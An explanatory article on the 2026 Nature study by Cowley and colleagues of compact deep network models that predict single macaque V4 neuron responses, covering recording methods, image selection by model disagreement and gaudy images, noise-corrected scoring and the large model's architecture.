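# The Cold Spring Harbor compact AI model of primate vision: how it was built, tested and interpreted

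## What the study built and the terms needed to follow it

The compact models of the visual cortex are very small artificial neural networks that each predict how strongly one nerve cell in a macaque monkey's brain will respond to a picture. The cells are in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual cortex, where neurons respond to edges, curves, textures and colours. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York published the models with Patricia Stan, Jonathan Pillow and Matthew Smith in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (*Nature*, February 2026). They started with a network of 60 million parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and compressed it into networks with about 5,000 times fewer parameters and comparable accuracy.

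Each compact model takes a picture and predicts the response of a single neuron as one number. The 2023 preprint by Cowley, Stan and colleagues, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, reports 219 such models for 219 neurons. None of them recognises objects. Given a photograph of a cat, a compact model returns a high or a low number and no label, and nothing combines the 219 numbers into a judgement about what the photograph contains. The models describe only how single cells respond to still pictures, but publicity for the work has suggested something broader. A caption in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* credits the team with recreating the primate visual system, and the headline of an NPR report, *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (WYSU, 2026), calls the result a brain.

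### Neurons, receptive fields and the route through the cortex

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. When pictures are shown in quick succession, the count for each picture is small. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) measured an average of about 21 spikes per second in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. They counted spikes for 60 milliseconds per picture, so the average count was little more than one. The count can also vary when the same picture is shown again. They recorded 262 neurons and kept the 166 for which the picture accounted for at least 15% of the variation in the count. A model given only the picture cannot predict the rest of that variation, so a fair score has to allow for it.

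A visual neuron responds to light in only one part of the scene, its receptive field. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Sherrington first used the term for an area of the body surface where a stimulus could set off a reflex, and Hartline later applied it to the retina. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the V1 of cats. Simple cells fire most to a bar of light or dark at one angle and in one place (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*). Complex cells also have a favoured angle but tolerate small shifts in the bar's position. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably collects input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places.

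Signals about the form and identity of objects pass from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes this route, the ventral stream, as the likely key to how quickly and accurately humans and macaques recognise objects. Along the route, receptive fields get larger and neurons respond to more complex shapes. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* lists these as short oriented edges in V1, the curvature of an object's outline in V4 and more complex shapes in IT. V4 takes its input mainly from V2 and sends output to IT, but *Receptor architecture of macaque and human early visual areas* notes that V4 also sends signals back to V2 and V3. The compact models leave out this feedback, so their signals flow only from image to response.

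The rhesus macaque's visual system has been studied in more detail than any other primate's and resembles the human one, according to *A Rich Source of Labels for Deep Network Models* (2016). It includes about thirty distinct visual regions in the cortex. Researchers can also implant electrodes in a monkey to record individual neurons, which they can seldom do in people. In *How good is the macaque monkey model of the human brain?*, Passingham (2009) cautions that human brains differ from macaque brains in the proportions of their regions and in fine structure. He recommends scanning both species and using the monkey's single-neuron recordings to explain the human area only where the scans agree. *Receptor architecture of macaque and human early visual areas* compares the densities of the receptor molecules through which neurons receive chemical signals, and reports that the lower part of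 V4 matched most closely between the species. This gives some support for comparing V4 in monkeys and humans, but similar chemistry does not establish similar computation, and Cowley's team recorded only from monkeys.

### The linear-nonlinear model and where it breaks down

For decades the standard way to describe a visual neuron was the linear-nonlinear model. It has one filter, a grid of weights laid over the receptive field. The model multiplies the brightness of each point by the weight at that point, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear step such as a threshold:

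response = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are brightnesses, the w's are weights, and f might set negative totals to zero. This model is appealing because one can look at the filter and see what the neuron responds to. The filter for one type of retinal cell is a white spot ringed with black, and the filter for a V1 simple cell is a few stripes at one angle.

The linear-nonlinear model's accuracy in these early stages depends on the images shown. In the preprint, Cowley and colleagues call it accurate for the retina and V1, and Touryan and Mazer (2015), in *Linear and non-linear properties of feature selectivity in V4 neurons*, say that a linear description often predicts V1 responses to both striped patterns and natural scenes. But on the natural images used by Cadena and colleagues, a linear-nonlinear model captured only 16.3% of the variation that any model could have explained,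 against roughly 50% for deep networks. Even in the retina, Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, identify two nonlinear mechanisms that contribute significantly to responses to natural stimuli. It is safest to treat the model as a good first description of early vision that is unusually easy to interpret.

A single filter fails more thoroughly in V4, partly because its responses to separate bars add up. Suppose a neuron responds to a thin white bar on black, wherever the bar falls in its receptive field. A filter that gives a total of 2 for the bar in each of five neighbouring places must give 10 for all five bars together, because it computes a weighted sum. But five bars side by side make a blank white patch, so a single filter that tolerates changes of position in this way responds most to a picture with no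 bar in it.

Touryan and Mazer found this kind of tolerance in real V4 cells. They recorded 91 neurons in two macaques while showing photographs through a mask with small, randomly placed windows, and identified the patches of each photograph that made a neuron fire. They compared those patches with the ones predicted by a nearly linear description, measured with striped patterns. In some neurons, the effective patch stayed effective when small eye movements shifted the image, while others showed little or no tolerance. One neuron had almost no preferred angle when tested with stripes, yet the patches that made it fire in two photographs had nearly perpendicular orientations. They also found parts of the image that suppressed firing, which the nearly linear description had not predicted.

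### Filters, layers and the ReLU

Convolutional networks, the family to which the compact models belong, avoid this difficulty by using many small filters in succession. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides over the image, computing a weighted sum at each position. For example, an image of a white vertical bar might be three pixels high and five wide, with every row reading 0 0 1 1 0, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A filter two pixels high and two wide might have −1 in both cells of its left column and +1 in both cells of its right column. Over the second and third pixels of the top two rows, the sum is −0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, because the image changes from dark to light there. Over the fourth and fifth pixels it is −2, because the image changes from light to dark. At the other positions along those two rows it is 0.

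The network then applies a threshold called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The grid of results is a feature map. In this example it has two identical rows, and the last column of the table shows the total for both.

| Each row of the image | Filter output at the four stops | After the ReLU | Sum over the whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
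| 0 0 1 1 0 (bar) | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 0 1 1 0 0 (bar moved left) | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 (blank white) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The sum stays the same when the bar moves, and it is zero for the blank patch. A single filter could not produce both results. Without the ReLU, the 2 and the −2 would cancel, and all three images would give zero.

One round of filtering and thresholding makes a layer. The next layer slides its own filters over the previous layer's feature maps, so it can combine edges into corners or curves, and a final set of weights turns the last maps into a prediction. Without a ReLU between them, two layers would be equivalent to one, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The filter in the example has four parameters, while a filter in the first layer of a compact model has 75 because it covers five by five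 pixels in three colours. Training sets all the parameters by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

These networks resemble the cortex by design. Lindsay traces them to the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima built in 1980 with alternating layers modeled on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. This design produces larger receptive fields and more complex features in successive layers. Lindsay argues that such a network deserves credit as a model of vision only for matching the brain in ways that its engineers did not build in.

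### Task-driven and data-driven models

Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported one such match in 2014. They showed macaques and networks the same images, then predicted each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the artificial units' activity. The networks had been trained to recognise objects, and those that did so more accurately also predicted the neurons better. The last layer gave the best predictions for IT and the layer before it for V4. A network used in this way is called a task-driven model. It learns its filters from a visual task, usually naming the object in a photograph, and the neural recordings are used only to fit the final weighted sum.

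A data-driven model learns its filters from the recordings. Xu, Gong and colleagues still divide the field into task-driven and data-driven models in *AVM* (2025), a paper on the mouse visual cortex. When Cadena and colleagues compared the two in V1 in 2019, the scores were nearly equal, but the task-driven model needed only a fifth of the pictures, while the data-driven one needed them all. This is a considerable advantage because recording time is scarce. However, a network trained to name objects won't necessarily contain exactly the features that a given neuron uses. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024), Cadena, Willeke and colleagues tested 23 networks that shared one architecture and one set of images and differed only in their task. Those trained to classify scenes and objects did best in V4, but the correlation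 between prediction and response reached only 0.41 there, compared with 0.69 in V1.

Cowley's team calls its large model data-driven, but the model also relies on a ready-made object-recognition network. That network's output feeds into further layers that the team trained on V4 responses.

Neither approach solves the problem the authors raise in the preprint: "Have we simply replaced one complicated system in vivo with another in silico?", that is, a living brain with a computer program. A model with tens of millions of parameters can predict a neuron's responses without revealing what steps lead from the picture to the spikes. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* notes that simple models are often more useful for understanding but struggle with natural scenes. The question was therefore how small a model can get before its predictions suffer. If the smallest accurate model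 of a V4 neuron still needed millions of parameters, the authors reasoned, one might give up on tracing its individual steps. If it turned out closer to the linear-nonlinear model, one could lay out its filters and interpret them. Because a small model can still be hard to interpret, the study also had to examine how at least one model worked.

### From conference poster to *Nature*

The first public version of the work was a poster at the COSYNE neuroscience conference in Lisbon on 18 March 2022. *Identifying and adaptively perturbing compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, 2022) described a large model with 90 million parameters and compact models 1,000 times smaller. The poster already included neurons that respond to small dots. In the preprint of 23 November 2023, the large model had 60 million parameters and the compact models were about 5,000 times smaller. The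 *Nature* abstract of 25 February 2026 keeps these figures, but Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's announcement of the paper still gives the older ratio of about one-thousandth of the size. Between preprint and publication, the work also expanded from V4 to include V1 and IT, and its main claim became more careful. The preprint's abstract calls the models then in use "needlessly large", while the published abstract challenges the idea that large networks are necessary to predict individual neurons.

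Cowley, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, listed both Cold Spring Harbor and Princeton as affiliations on the preprint. He had also worked with Pillow, a Princeton professor, on matching a network's units to visual neurons in the fruit fly. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's list of his papers dates that study to May 2024, in *Nature*. Smith is a professor of biomedical engineering at Carnegie Mellon, and in *Small Models, Big Insights into Vision*, Pecchia describes Stan as a postdoctoral associate there. According to the preprint, all four conceived and designed the study. Cowley designed, trained and analysed the models and wrote the manuscript with input from the others. He and Stan ran the experiments that used a model to choose the next pictures to show, with Cowley supplying the images and Stan recording the neurons.

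## Recording neurons and choosing the pictures

Cowley and colleagues report in the preprint that they recorded the data for the compact models from three adult male rhesus macaques between September 2019 and November 2021. They implanted a grid of 96 electrodes in V4 on the left side of each monkey's brain. Each electrode was a millimetre long and 0.4 millimetres from its neighbours. The tips sit outside the cells and pick up spikes from nearby neurons, and software separates those spikes from electrical noise.

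A V4 neuron's receptive field moves with the eyes, so the monkey had to keep its gaze still while the pictures appeared. Each trial began with a blue dot in the middle of the screen. After the monkey had looked at the dot for 150 milliseconds, six or eight pictures appeared one at a time for 100 milliseconds each, with 100 milliseconds of grey in between. They were below and to the right of the dot, in the recorded neurons' receptive fields. Then the dot vanished, a target appeared elsewhere on the screen, and the monkey got a drink for looking at it. If the monkey looked away too early, it got no drink and had to wait one second for the next trial. The task did not require it to recognise anything in the pictures or make any choice about them.

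For each picture, the team counted a neuron's spikes over 100 milliseconds, starting 50 milliseconds after the picture appeared because signals take time to reach V4. The count stopped 50 milliseconds before the next picture appeared. The models learn to predict the average of these counts over repeated showings of the same picture. Counting spikes discards any information that a neuron conveys through their timing within the window.

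### Fifty sessions and the question of repeats

The team ran 50 sessions across three monkeys (7, 29 and 14 sessions). Each session yielded 21 to 89 neurons, with a median of 58. The team used 44 sessions to train the large model, one to choose its settings and four to test it. In the remaining session, they showed pictures from another laboratory's earlier V4 study to compare results. The test sessions used only random photographs that no model had been trained on.

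The preprint gives about 78,000 unique pictures for the 44 training sessions, but the authors have also reported about 75,000 for 45 sessions. The sessions listed in the preprint add up to 77,757 pictures, of which 71,117 belong to the 44 sessions marked for training, so the figure of 78,000 seems to include the pictures held back for testing.

Recording time was limited because a session ended when the monkey had drunk enough to lose interest. The team could use that time to show new pictures or repeat old ones. Repeats reduce noise, but each additional one helps less. If a neuron's spike count for one picture typically varies by 2 spikes between showings, the average of 4 showings is uncertain by about 1 spike, and the average of 16 by about half a spike. The 12 extra showings could instead be used for 12 new pictures.

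According to the preprint, each session used 400 to 3,000 pictures, typically about 2,000, with 2 to 24 showings of each. One session had 2,000 pictures with 2 showings each, and another had 1,200 with 24. The team showed the whole set in random order, then again in a new order, and so on until the monkey stopped. They discarded any picture the monkey had seen only once, but kept showings from failed trials if the monkey was still looking at the dot while the picture was on the screen.

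Other groups have divided recording time differently. For the V1 recordings in *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification*, two macaques saw 34,000 and 49,000 training pictures once each, and another 1,000 pictures ten times for validation. Training data can be noisy because errors on single pictures partly cancel across thousands of them, but test data should be cleaner because noise in the recorded response can look like an error in the model. Cowley's team showed its training pictures more than once, but its test sessions were still among the better measured, with medians of 6 to 20 showings per picture.

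Cowley and colleagues promised in their preprint to release the responses, pictures, model weights and code by the time of publication. The Cold Spring Harbor repository's entry for their *Nature* paper links to a public dataset.

### Photographs on which the model disagrees with itself

Only about two-fifths of the training pictures were random photographs. Adding up the preprint's list by type gives these totals for the 44 training sessions:

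| Type of picture | Number |
|---|---|
| Random photographs | 28,343 |
| Photographs on which the large model's members disagreed | 6,300 |
| Gaudy images | 14,333 |
| Pictures found or made to drive a model's response or test its predictions | 19,957 |
| Stripes, dots and other artificial patterns | 1,584 |
| Pictures from the earlier V4 study | 600 |

The random photographs came from a pool of 12 million that people uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The team cropped each one to a square and shrank it to 112 by 112 pixels. The photographs have no labels and need not show any particular object. The study's object-recognition networks had been trained on the ImageNet collection, so the team chose Flickr mainly to avoid the risk of testing them on pictures from their training data.

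For some of the other photographs, the team used a closed loop, in which a model trained on past recordings chooses the next pictures. Pillow and Park (2016) describe the general method in *Adaptive Bayesian Methods for Closed-Loop Neurophysiology*. Experimenters fit a statistical model to all the stimuli and responses so far, define a measure of what they want to learn, and show the stimulus that scores highest on it. Pillow and Park recommend this especially when time is short and a neuron's response depends on many parameters, as it does in V4. Cowley has since promoted closed-loop experiments in a *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* article, *Time to let the model speak for itself with closed-loop neurophysiology* (2025).

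The V4 loop ran from one session to the next, with no adjustment while the monkey was watching. Cowley and Pillow (2020) explain in *High-contrast "gaudy" images improve the training of deep neural network models* that experimenters choose pictures in batches because extracting spike counts from the raw voltages takes too long to do between pictures.

Cowley's team chose pictures by how much the large model's members disagreed about them. The large model averages the predictions of 25 networks, which share a design but start training from different random weights. Before a closed-loop session, the team trained these networks on all earlier sessions and ran 500,000 random photographs through them. They then scored each photograph x by the variance of the predictions, averaged over the neurons from the latest session:

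disagreement(x) = average over neurons of [ average over networks of (prediction − mean prediction)² ]

The photographs with the highest scores went into the next session. Here is the calculation for three networks, two neurons and three photographs, with invented numbers:

| Photograph | Predictions for neuron 1 | Variance | Predictions for neuron 2 | Variance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
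| A | 4, 5, 6 | 0.67 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 1, 5, 9 | 10.67 | 3, 3, 6 | 2 | 6.33 |
| C | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0, 6, 6 | 8 | 4 |

The rule selects B. For neuron 1, A and B have the same mean prediction of 5, but the three networks' predictions for B differ widely, so at least two of them must be wrong. Recording the real response will show which ones, and training can then correct them. Photograph C has the highest prediction for neuron 1, but the rule selects photographs for uncertainty, not for strong responses.

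In simulations, Cowley and Pillow found that the pictures on which the networks disagreed most also had the largest prediction errors, as the method requires. But the 25 networks are trained on the same recordings and receive the same features from one object-recognition network, so they could all make the same wrong prediction for a picture, and the method would not select it.

Researchers also use disagreement among models to choose between rival theories. Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte reviewed this work in 2026. According to Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*, they argue that very different models can fit the same data about equally well, so experimenters learn most from stimuli for which the models' predictions conflict. Cowley's team used the same idea to improve a single model.

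### Gaudy images

The team chose other pictures without consulting the model at all. A gaudy image is a photograph with every colour value pushed to one of its two extremes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The V4 experiments used a simple rule: if a value is above the picture's average for that colour, it becomes 255, and otherwise it becomes 0. Suppose a picture has only four pixels, with averages of 120 for red, 75 for green and 60 for blue:

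| Original pixel (red, green, blue) | Gaudy pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 120, 40 | 255, 255, 0 | orange becomes yellow |
| 180, 80, 50 | 255, 255, 0 | reddish brown becomes yellow |
| 60, 40, 20 | 0, 0, 0 | dark brown becomes black |
| 40, 60, 130 | 0, 0, 255 | dull blue becomes bright blue |

Each pixel has three values, and each value has two possible settings, so a gaudy image can contain at most eight colours. Cowley and Pillow's original version compared every value with a single average for the whole picture, which is 85 in this example. That rule would have changed the second pixel's green value from 80 to 0, making the pixel red.

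The idea came from the theory of fitting a linear model, in which the response is a weighted sum of pixel values plus noise. Suppose the model has a single pixel and therefore a single weight to estimate. If x is the pixel's distance from its average brightness in each picture, then

expected squared error in the weight = (noise variance) ÷ (sum of x² over all pictures)

If the pixel is 10 units from its average in each of four pictures, the squared differences sum to 400. If it is 100 units away in each, they sum to 40,000 and the expected error is a hundred times smaller. The neuron's responses don't appear in the formula, so an experimenter can pick the best pictures before recording anything. The same conclusion holds with many pixels, and the most useful pictures vary most in the directions where earlier pictures varied least.

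V4 neurons are not linear, so the theory does not guarantee that gaudy images will help with them. Cowley and Pillow tested the idea using units from the middle layers of object-recognition networks as stand-ins for neurons. They trained models to predict the units' responses over 30 simulated sessions of 500 pictures each, and tested them on ordinary photographs. Models trained on half gaudy and half ordinary pictures learned faster than those trained on ordinary pictures alone. The mixture also worked better than gaudy images alone, which differed too much from the test photographs.

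Most of the benefit seems to come from edges. When Cowley and Pillow blurred the gaudy images, the models did worse. When they applied the rule only to the 10% of pixels with the strongest edges, the models did at least as well as with fully gaudy images. Applying it to the 10% with the weakest edges brought no such gain. Gaudy images also did at least as well as three methods that chose pictures during training, two of them based on disagreement. In the simplest simulations, with a linear unit or one with a ReLU, ordinary photographs led to the same accuracy after about 50 sessions, so gaudy images only saved recording time.

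Cowley and Pillow did not settle whether real neurons would behave like the simulated ones. The team checked this with the V4 recordings. They took 30 sessions that included both random photographs and specially chosen pictures (disagreement and gaudy images), sampled equal numbers of each, and trained one version of the large model on each set. They then tested both versions on the four held-out sessions of random photographs. The version trained on the chosen pictures predicted those responses better, even though the other version had trained on the same kind of picture as the test.

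This is good evidence that choosing pictures helps, but the preprint shows the size of the gain only in a graph. The comparison also pools the two types of chosen picture. Gaudy images outnumbered disagreement images by more than two to one across the training sessions, and making gaudy images doesn't require a model or a loop between sessions. The result therefore can't establish how much the closed loop contributed.

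### Is it the same neuron the next day?

The electrodes stayed in the brain between sessions, but the neurons near their tips could change. The grid may shift slightly when a monkey moves around its home cage, and glial tissue (the brain's non-neuronal cells) builds up around the electrodes over time. The number of neurons the team could detect varied from session to session, even in the same animal.

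Researchers who image neurons through a microscope have more information for identifying the same neurons from day to day. For the V1 recordings in *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification*, they followed about 300 neurons in each monkey over five days, using visible landmarks and the neurons' responses to 200 "fingerprint" pictures shown every day.

Cowley's team instead treated each session as a new set of neurons. All sessions share most of the large model's weights, but each has its own final set, which converts the shared features into predictions for that day's neurons. This let the team keep every usable neuron without matching neurons across days. However, responses to a picture repeated on different days cannot be averaged for one neuron, and the same cell may be counted more than once. The 219 neurons with compact models come from the four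 test sessions. Of these, 144 come from two sessions with one monkey, four months apart, so some may be the same cell recorded twice.

The team could not rely on this assumption when testing a compact model on the neuron it described, because the test pictures had to be shown in a later session. For each neuron recorded in that session, they compared its responses to the other pictures with every compact model's predictions, and paired it with the model that fitted best. They left out the test pictures so that a successful test could not simply result from the matching. This procedure finds the most similar model, but it cannot prove that the team had recorded the original neuron again.

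One electrode can also pick up several cells whose spikes look alike. The authors acknowledge that their data probably include such mixtures, and they call every recorded unit a neuron for simplicity. They removed units that fired less than once per second or whose responses to the pictures were too weak relative to the noise, but neither rule removes mixtures. A compact model fitted to a mixed unit could combine the preferences of two cells, and someone reading its filters could not tell.

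The team also did not verify which layers of the cortex the neurons came from. Cortical layers are sheets of cells stacked through the cortex's depth, and are unrelated to the layers of an artificial neural network. V4 is about two millimetres thick, so the team estimates that its one-millimetre electrodes reached layers 4 and 5. To confirm this, they would have had to kill the monkeys and examine the tissue.

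## Training the large model and scoring its predictions

Cowley and colleagues score their models by noise-corrected R², the share of a neuron's repeatable response variation that a model predicts. They correct for noise because each recorded response is an average over a limited number of showings and still contains some noise, so even a model that predicted the neuron's exact long-run average for every picture would not match the recording perfectly.

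Suppose a neuron's long-run average spike count has a variance of 9 across pictures, while its spike count for any one picture has a variance of 20 across showings. Averaging 10 showings cuts this second variance, the noise, to 20 ÷ 10 = 2, so the recorded averages have a total variance of 9 + 2 = 11. A perfect model predicts the differences between pictures but not the noise, so its raw R² is 9/11, or about 0.82. With only 2 showings per picture, the noise variance would be 10 and the same model would score 9/19, or about 0.47. A low raw score can therefore come from a bad model or from too few showings.

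Cowley's team removes the effect of noise with a formula that Pospisil and Bair derived in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (2021). Raw R² is the squared correlation between the predictions and the recorded averages. Let pᵢ be the prediction for picture i and zᵢ the recorded average, each measured from its own mean over all the pictures. Then

raw R² = (Σ pᵢzᵢ)² ÷ (Σ pᵢ² × Σ zᵢ²)

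Noise adds a little to the top of this fraction, on average, and much more to the bottom. Pospisil and Bair worked out both amounts and subtracted them. With M pictures, K showings of each and a noise variance of σ² per showing,

noise-corrected R² = [(Σ pᵢzᵢ)² − (σ²/K) Σ pᵢ²] ÷ [Σ pᵢ² × Σ zᵢ² − (σ²/K)(M − 1) Σ pᵢ²]

For the perfect model in the example, tested on 1,000 pictures with 10 showings each, the formula gives these values on average:

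| | Raw value | Amount due to noise | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the fraction | 81,018,000 | 18,000 | 81,000,000 |
| Bottom of the fraction | 98,982,000 | 17,982,000 | 81,000,000 |
| R² | 0.82 | | 1 |

Correcting for noise would raise the score of a model that predicted half of the repeatable variation from 0.41 to 0.50. Cowley's team estimates the noise variance, σ², from the spread of the counts for each picture and averages it over the pictures.

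Because the score is a squared correlation, it depends only on how closely the predictions rise and fall with the responses. A model that predicted twice the correct number of spikes for every picture would score as well as one that predicted the correct number.

The correction is right on average but can be far off for a single neuron. Pospisil and Bair simulated a perfect model of a fairly noisy neuron, with 362 pictures and 4 showings of each. The raw score averaged 0.67 and the corrected score 1.00, but 90% of the corrected scores fell between 0.93 and 1.07. About half were above 1, which is impossible for a true share, but capping these at 1 would make the average too low. The corrected score is much less reliable for very noisy neurons. For one real neuron in MT, a visual area that responds to motion, the variance due to the stimulus was only 0.05 of the noise variance, and the corrected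 score was 1.81. Cowley's team left out neurons for which this ratio was below 0.15. In the worked example, the ratio is 9/20, or 0.45.

### Why Brain-Score gives higher numbers

Many V4 studies use an older method to correct for noise. Cowley and colleagues compare their scores with those from the version used by Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks object-recognition networks by how closely they match the brain. This version estimates the noise by randomly splitting the showings of each picture into two halves, averaging the responses in each half and correlating the two sets of averages.

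In the example, each half has 5 showings and a noise variance of 20 ÷ 5 = 4, so the correlation between halves is 9/13, or about 0.69. Half the data gives noisier averages than all of it, so the method then applies the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the correlation between two full sets of 10 showings:

reliability = 2 × 0.69 ÷ (1 + 0.69) = 0.82

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives this step from classical test theory. The result is again 9/11, the raw R² of a perfect model, so reliability is the ceiling for R², even though it is calculated from a correlation. The ceiling for the correlation is the square root of reliability, about 0.90 here. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses the square root of reliability as the correlation ceiling for neurons in IT.

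Cowley and colleagues' pseudocode for Brain-Score, however, divides the raw R² by the square of the reliability, which lowers the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.67. A perfect model then scores 0.82 ÷ 0.67 = 1.22, and a model that predicts half of the repeatable variation scores 0.61. In general, the result is roughly the true share divided by the reliability, so it exceeds 1 whenever the true share is larger than the reliability. Pospisil and Bair's simulations support this. When they tested a similar split-half score from Yamins and colleagues on a simulated neuron with a reliability of 0.5 and a model with a true share of 0.5, the score averaged 1.04.

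Cowley and colleagues computed both scores for their 219 test neurons, using the same predictions from an object-recognition network. The mean was 0.54 with Brain-Score's method and 0.41 with their noise-corrected R², and they report a typical difference of about 0.15. Some neurons scored above 1 with Brain-Score's method. They attribute this to too few showings, which fits the calculation because fewer showings mean lower reliability. The noise-corrected R² can also exceed 1, but its errors go in both directions and mostly cancel over many neurons. The two scores still rank neurons similarly, with a correlation of 0.84.

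### From picture to prediction

The large model starts with ResNet50, a widely used object-recognition network. Cowley's team kept ResNet50's weights fixed and used its layers only up to a middle one. The output of that layer goes to the large model's 25 small networks. For one picture, the steps are:

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, up to the middle layer | 1,024 maps of 14 × 14 |
| Small network, layer 1 | 512 maps of 14 × 14 |
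| Small network, layer 2 | 512 maps of 7 × 7 |
| Small network, layers 3 to 6 | 512 maps of 7 × 7 |
| Readout | one number per neuron |
| Average over the 25 networks | one number per neuron |

Layer 1 computes each point in its maps from a weighted sum of the 1,024 incoming maps at the same position. Layer 2 moves its three-by-three filters two positions at a time, which halves the height and width of the maps. Each of the next four layers is a small block that filters the maps twice and adds the result to the maps it received, so it needs to learn only a correction to its input.

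Most of these layers save parameters by using separable filters. An ordinary three-by-three filter that covers 512 maps has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights, so making 256 new maps takes about 1.18 million weights. A separable layer first applies one three-by-three filter to each incoming map, which takes 4,608 weights in total. It then makes each new map from a weighted sum of the filtered ones, which takes another 512 × 256 = 131,072 weights, for a total of about 136,000, almost nine times fewer. Even so, the layer sizes in the preprint imply about 2 million weights for each small network, so the 25 networks account for most of the large model's 60 million parameters.

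The readout is the last weighted sum, which turns the 512 maps into a prediction for one neuron. An ordinary readout has a separate weight for every position in every map, or 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 weights per neuron. A session has at most a few thousand pictures, so a fit with that many weights can easily match accidents of the training data and then predict new pictures badly, a problem known as overfitting. Cowley's team used a factorised readout, which has one set of weights for position and another for the maps:

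predicted response = Σₖ mₖ (Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼₖ)

Here Xᵢⱼₖ is the value at row i and column j of map k. The spatial weights s reduce each map to a single number, and the mixing weights m combine those numbers. This takes 7 × 7 + 512 = 561 weights instead of 25,088, but the same spatial weights apply to every map. The readout therefore cannot model a neuron that responds to a curve only in the upper half of its receptive field and to a colour only in the lower half, unless one of the maps already combines the two.

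The factorised readout gave a median score of 0.61 for the large model on the four test sessions, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary readout. For ResNet50's own features, the medians were 0.46 and 0.43 respectively. The authors suggest that the gain was smaller than in earlier studies because they had roughly twice as many pictures per session.

As training went through the sessions, the team adjusted the 25 networks' shared weights together with the current session's readout. They reset the readout to zero each time they came to a session, because continuing from the previously trained one led to overfitting. They also rescaled each neuron's responses to the same mean and spread so that neurons with highly variable firing would not dominate the training. They used the validation session, which was reserved for choosing the model's settings, to decide when to stop training as well.

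### Accuracy and what improved it

The abstract of the *Nature* paper by Cowley and colleagues describes the large model as "highly predictive" but gives no scores, so the scores here come from the preprint. The median noise-corrected R² over the 219 test neurons is 0.60, and the medians for the four sessions range from 0.55 to 0.63. The model therefore leaves about 40% of the repeatable variation in a typical neuron's responses unexplained, at least for photographs like those in the test.

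For comparison, the team tested nine object-recognition networks as task-driven models. They used the validation session to pick the best layer of each network, then fitted a readout from that layer to the V4 responses. The networks scored about 0.40 on average, and ResNet50 did best with a median of 0.45. A copy of ResNet50 with random weights reached only 0.13, so most of ResNet50's success comes from what it learned about objects rather than from the arrangement of its layers.

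The neurons in the test sessions were only partly new to the large model. No network had trained on their responses from those sessions, but the readout has to be fitted to each neuron's own responses. The team fitted it using three-quarters of a session's pictures and predicted the responses to the remaining quarter, then rotated the quarters until every picture had a prediction. With about 1,000 pictures per session, each readout was fitted to about 750. The score therefore measures how well the model's features predict a neuron's responses once some of that neuron's responses are available. The test neurons also came from the same three monkeys and the same electrodes as the training data, and a few may have been cells already in that data.

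Cowley and colleagues attribute the large model's advantage over ResNet50 to four changes. They tested the changes one at a time, and their graphs show higher scores with each.

The first was to put nonlinear layers between ResNet50 and the readout. Most earlier studies used only a weighted sum of a network's features. To measure the difference, the team trained a version with just the first two layers of the small networks and no ReLUs, which amounts to a weighted sum. They then added blocks with ReLUs and settled on four. A feature that matters to V4 but not to naming objects may be missing from ResNet50's features, but nonlinear layers may still be able to compute it by combining several others.

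When the team trained versions of the model on random subsets of the recording sessions, accuracy also rose with the number of sessions. Data from one day can improve predictions for neurons recorded on another because all sessions train the same shared weights. A separate model for each session would have had only about 2,000 pictures to learn from.

Averaging many networks also improved the predictions, because each network overfits in its own way. Suppose each network's average squared error is 5, of which 3 comes from mistakes that all the networks make and 2 from mistakes unique to that network. If the unique mistakes are unrelated, averaging 5 networks reduces the error to 3 + 2/5 = 3.4, averaging 25 reduces it to 3.08, and averaging 40 reduces it only to 3.05, because the shared mistakes keep it above 3. The team trained 40 networks, tested groups of different sizes and chose 25, partly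 because they also needed a good estimate of how much the networks disagreed about each picture.

The remaining change was to train on gaudy images and photographs chosen for disagreement. Because the team tested the changes separately, the graphs do not show how much each contributed to the total gain. The effects of the changes may also depend on one another. For example, the nonlinear layers have millions of weights to train and would probably help less if trained on data from only a few sessions.

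Accounts of the work describe the overall gain differently. The preprint puts the large model 50% ahead of current task-driven models, while Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory puts the lead over competing models at more than 30%. The preprint's scores are consistent with both:

| Baseline | Large model ÷ baseline | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task-driven network, about 0.40 | 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.50 | 50% |
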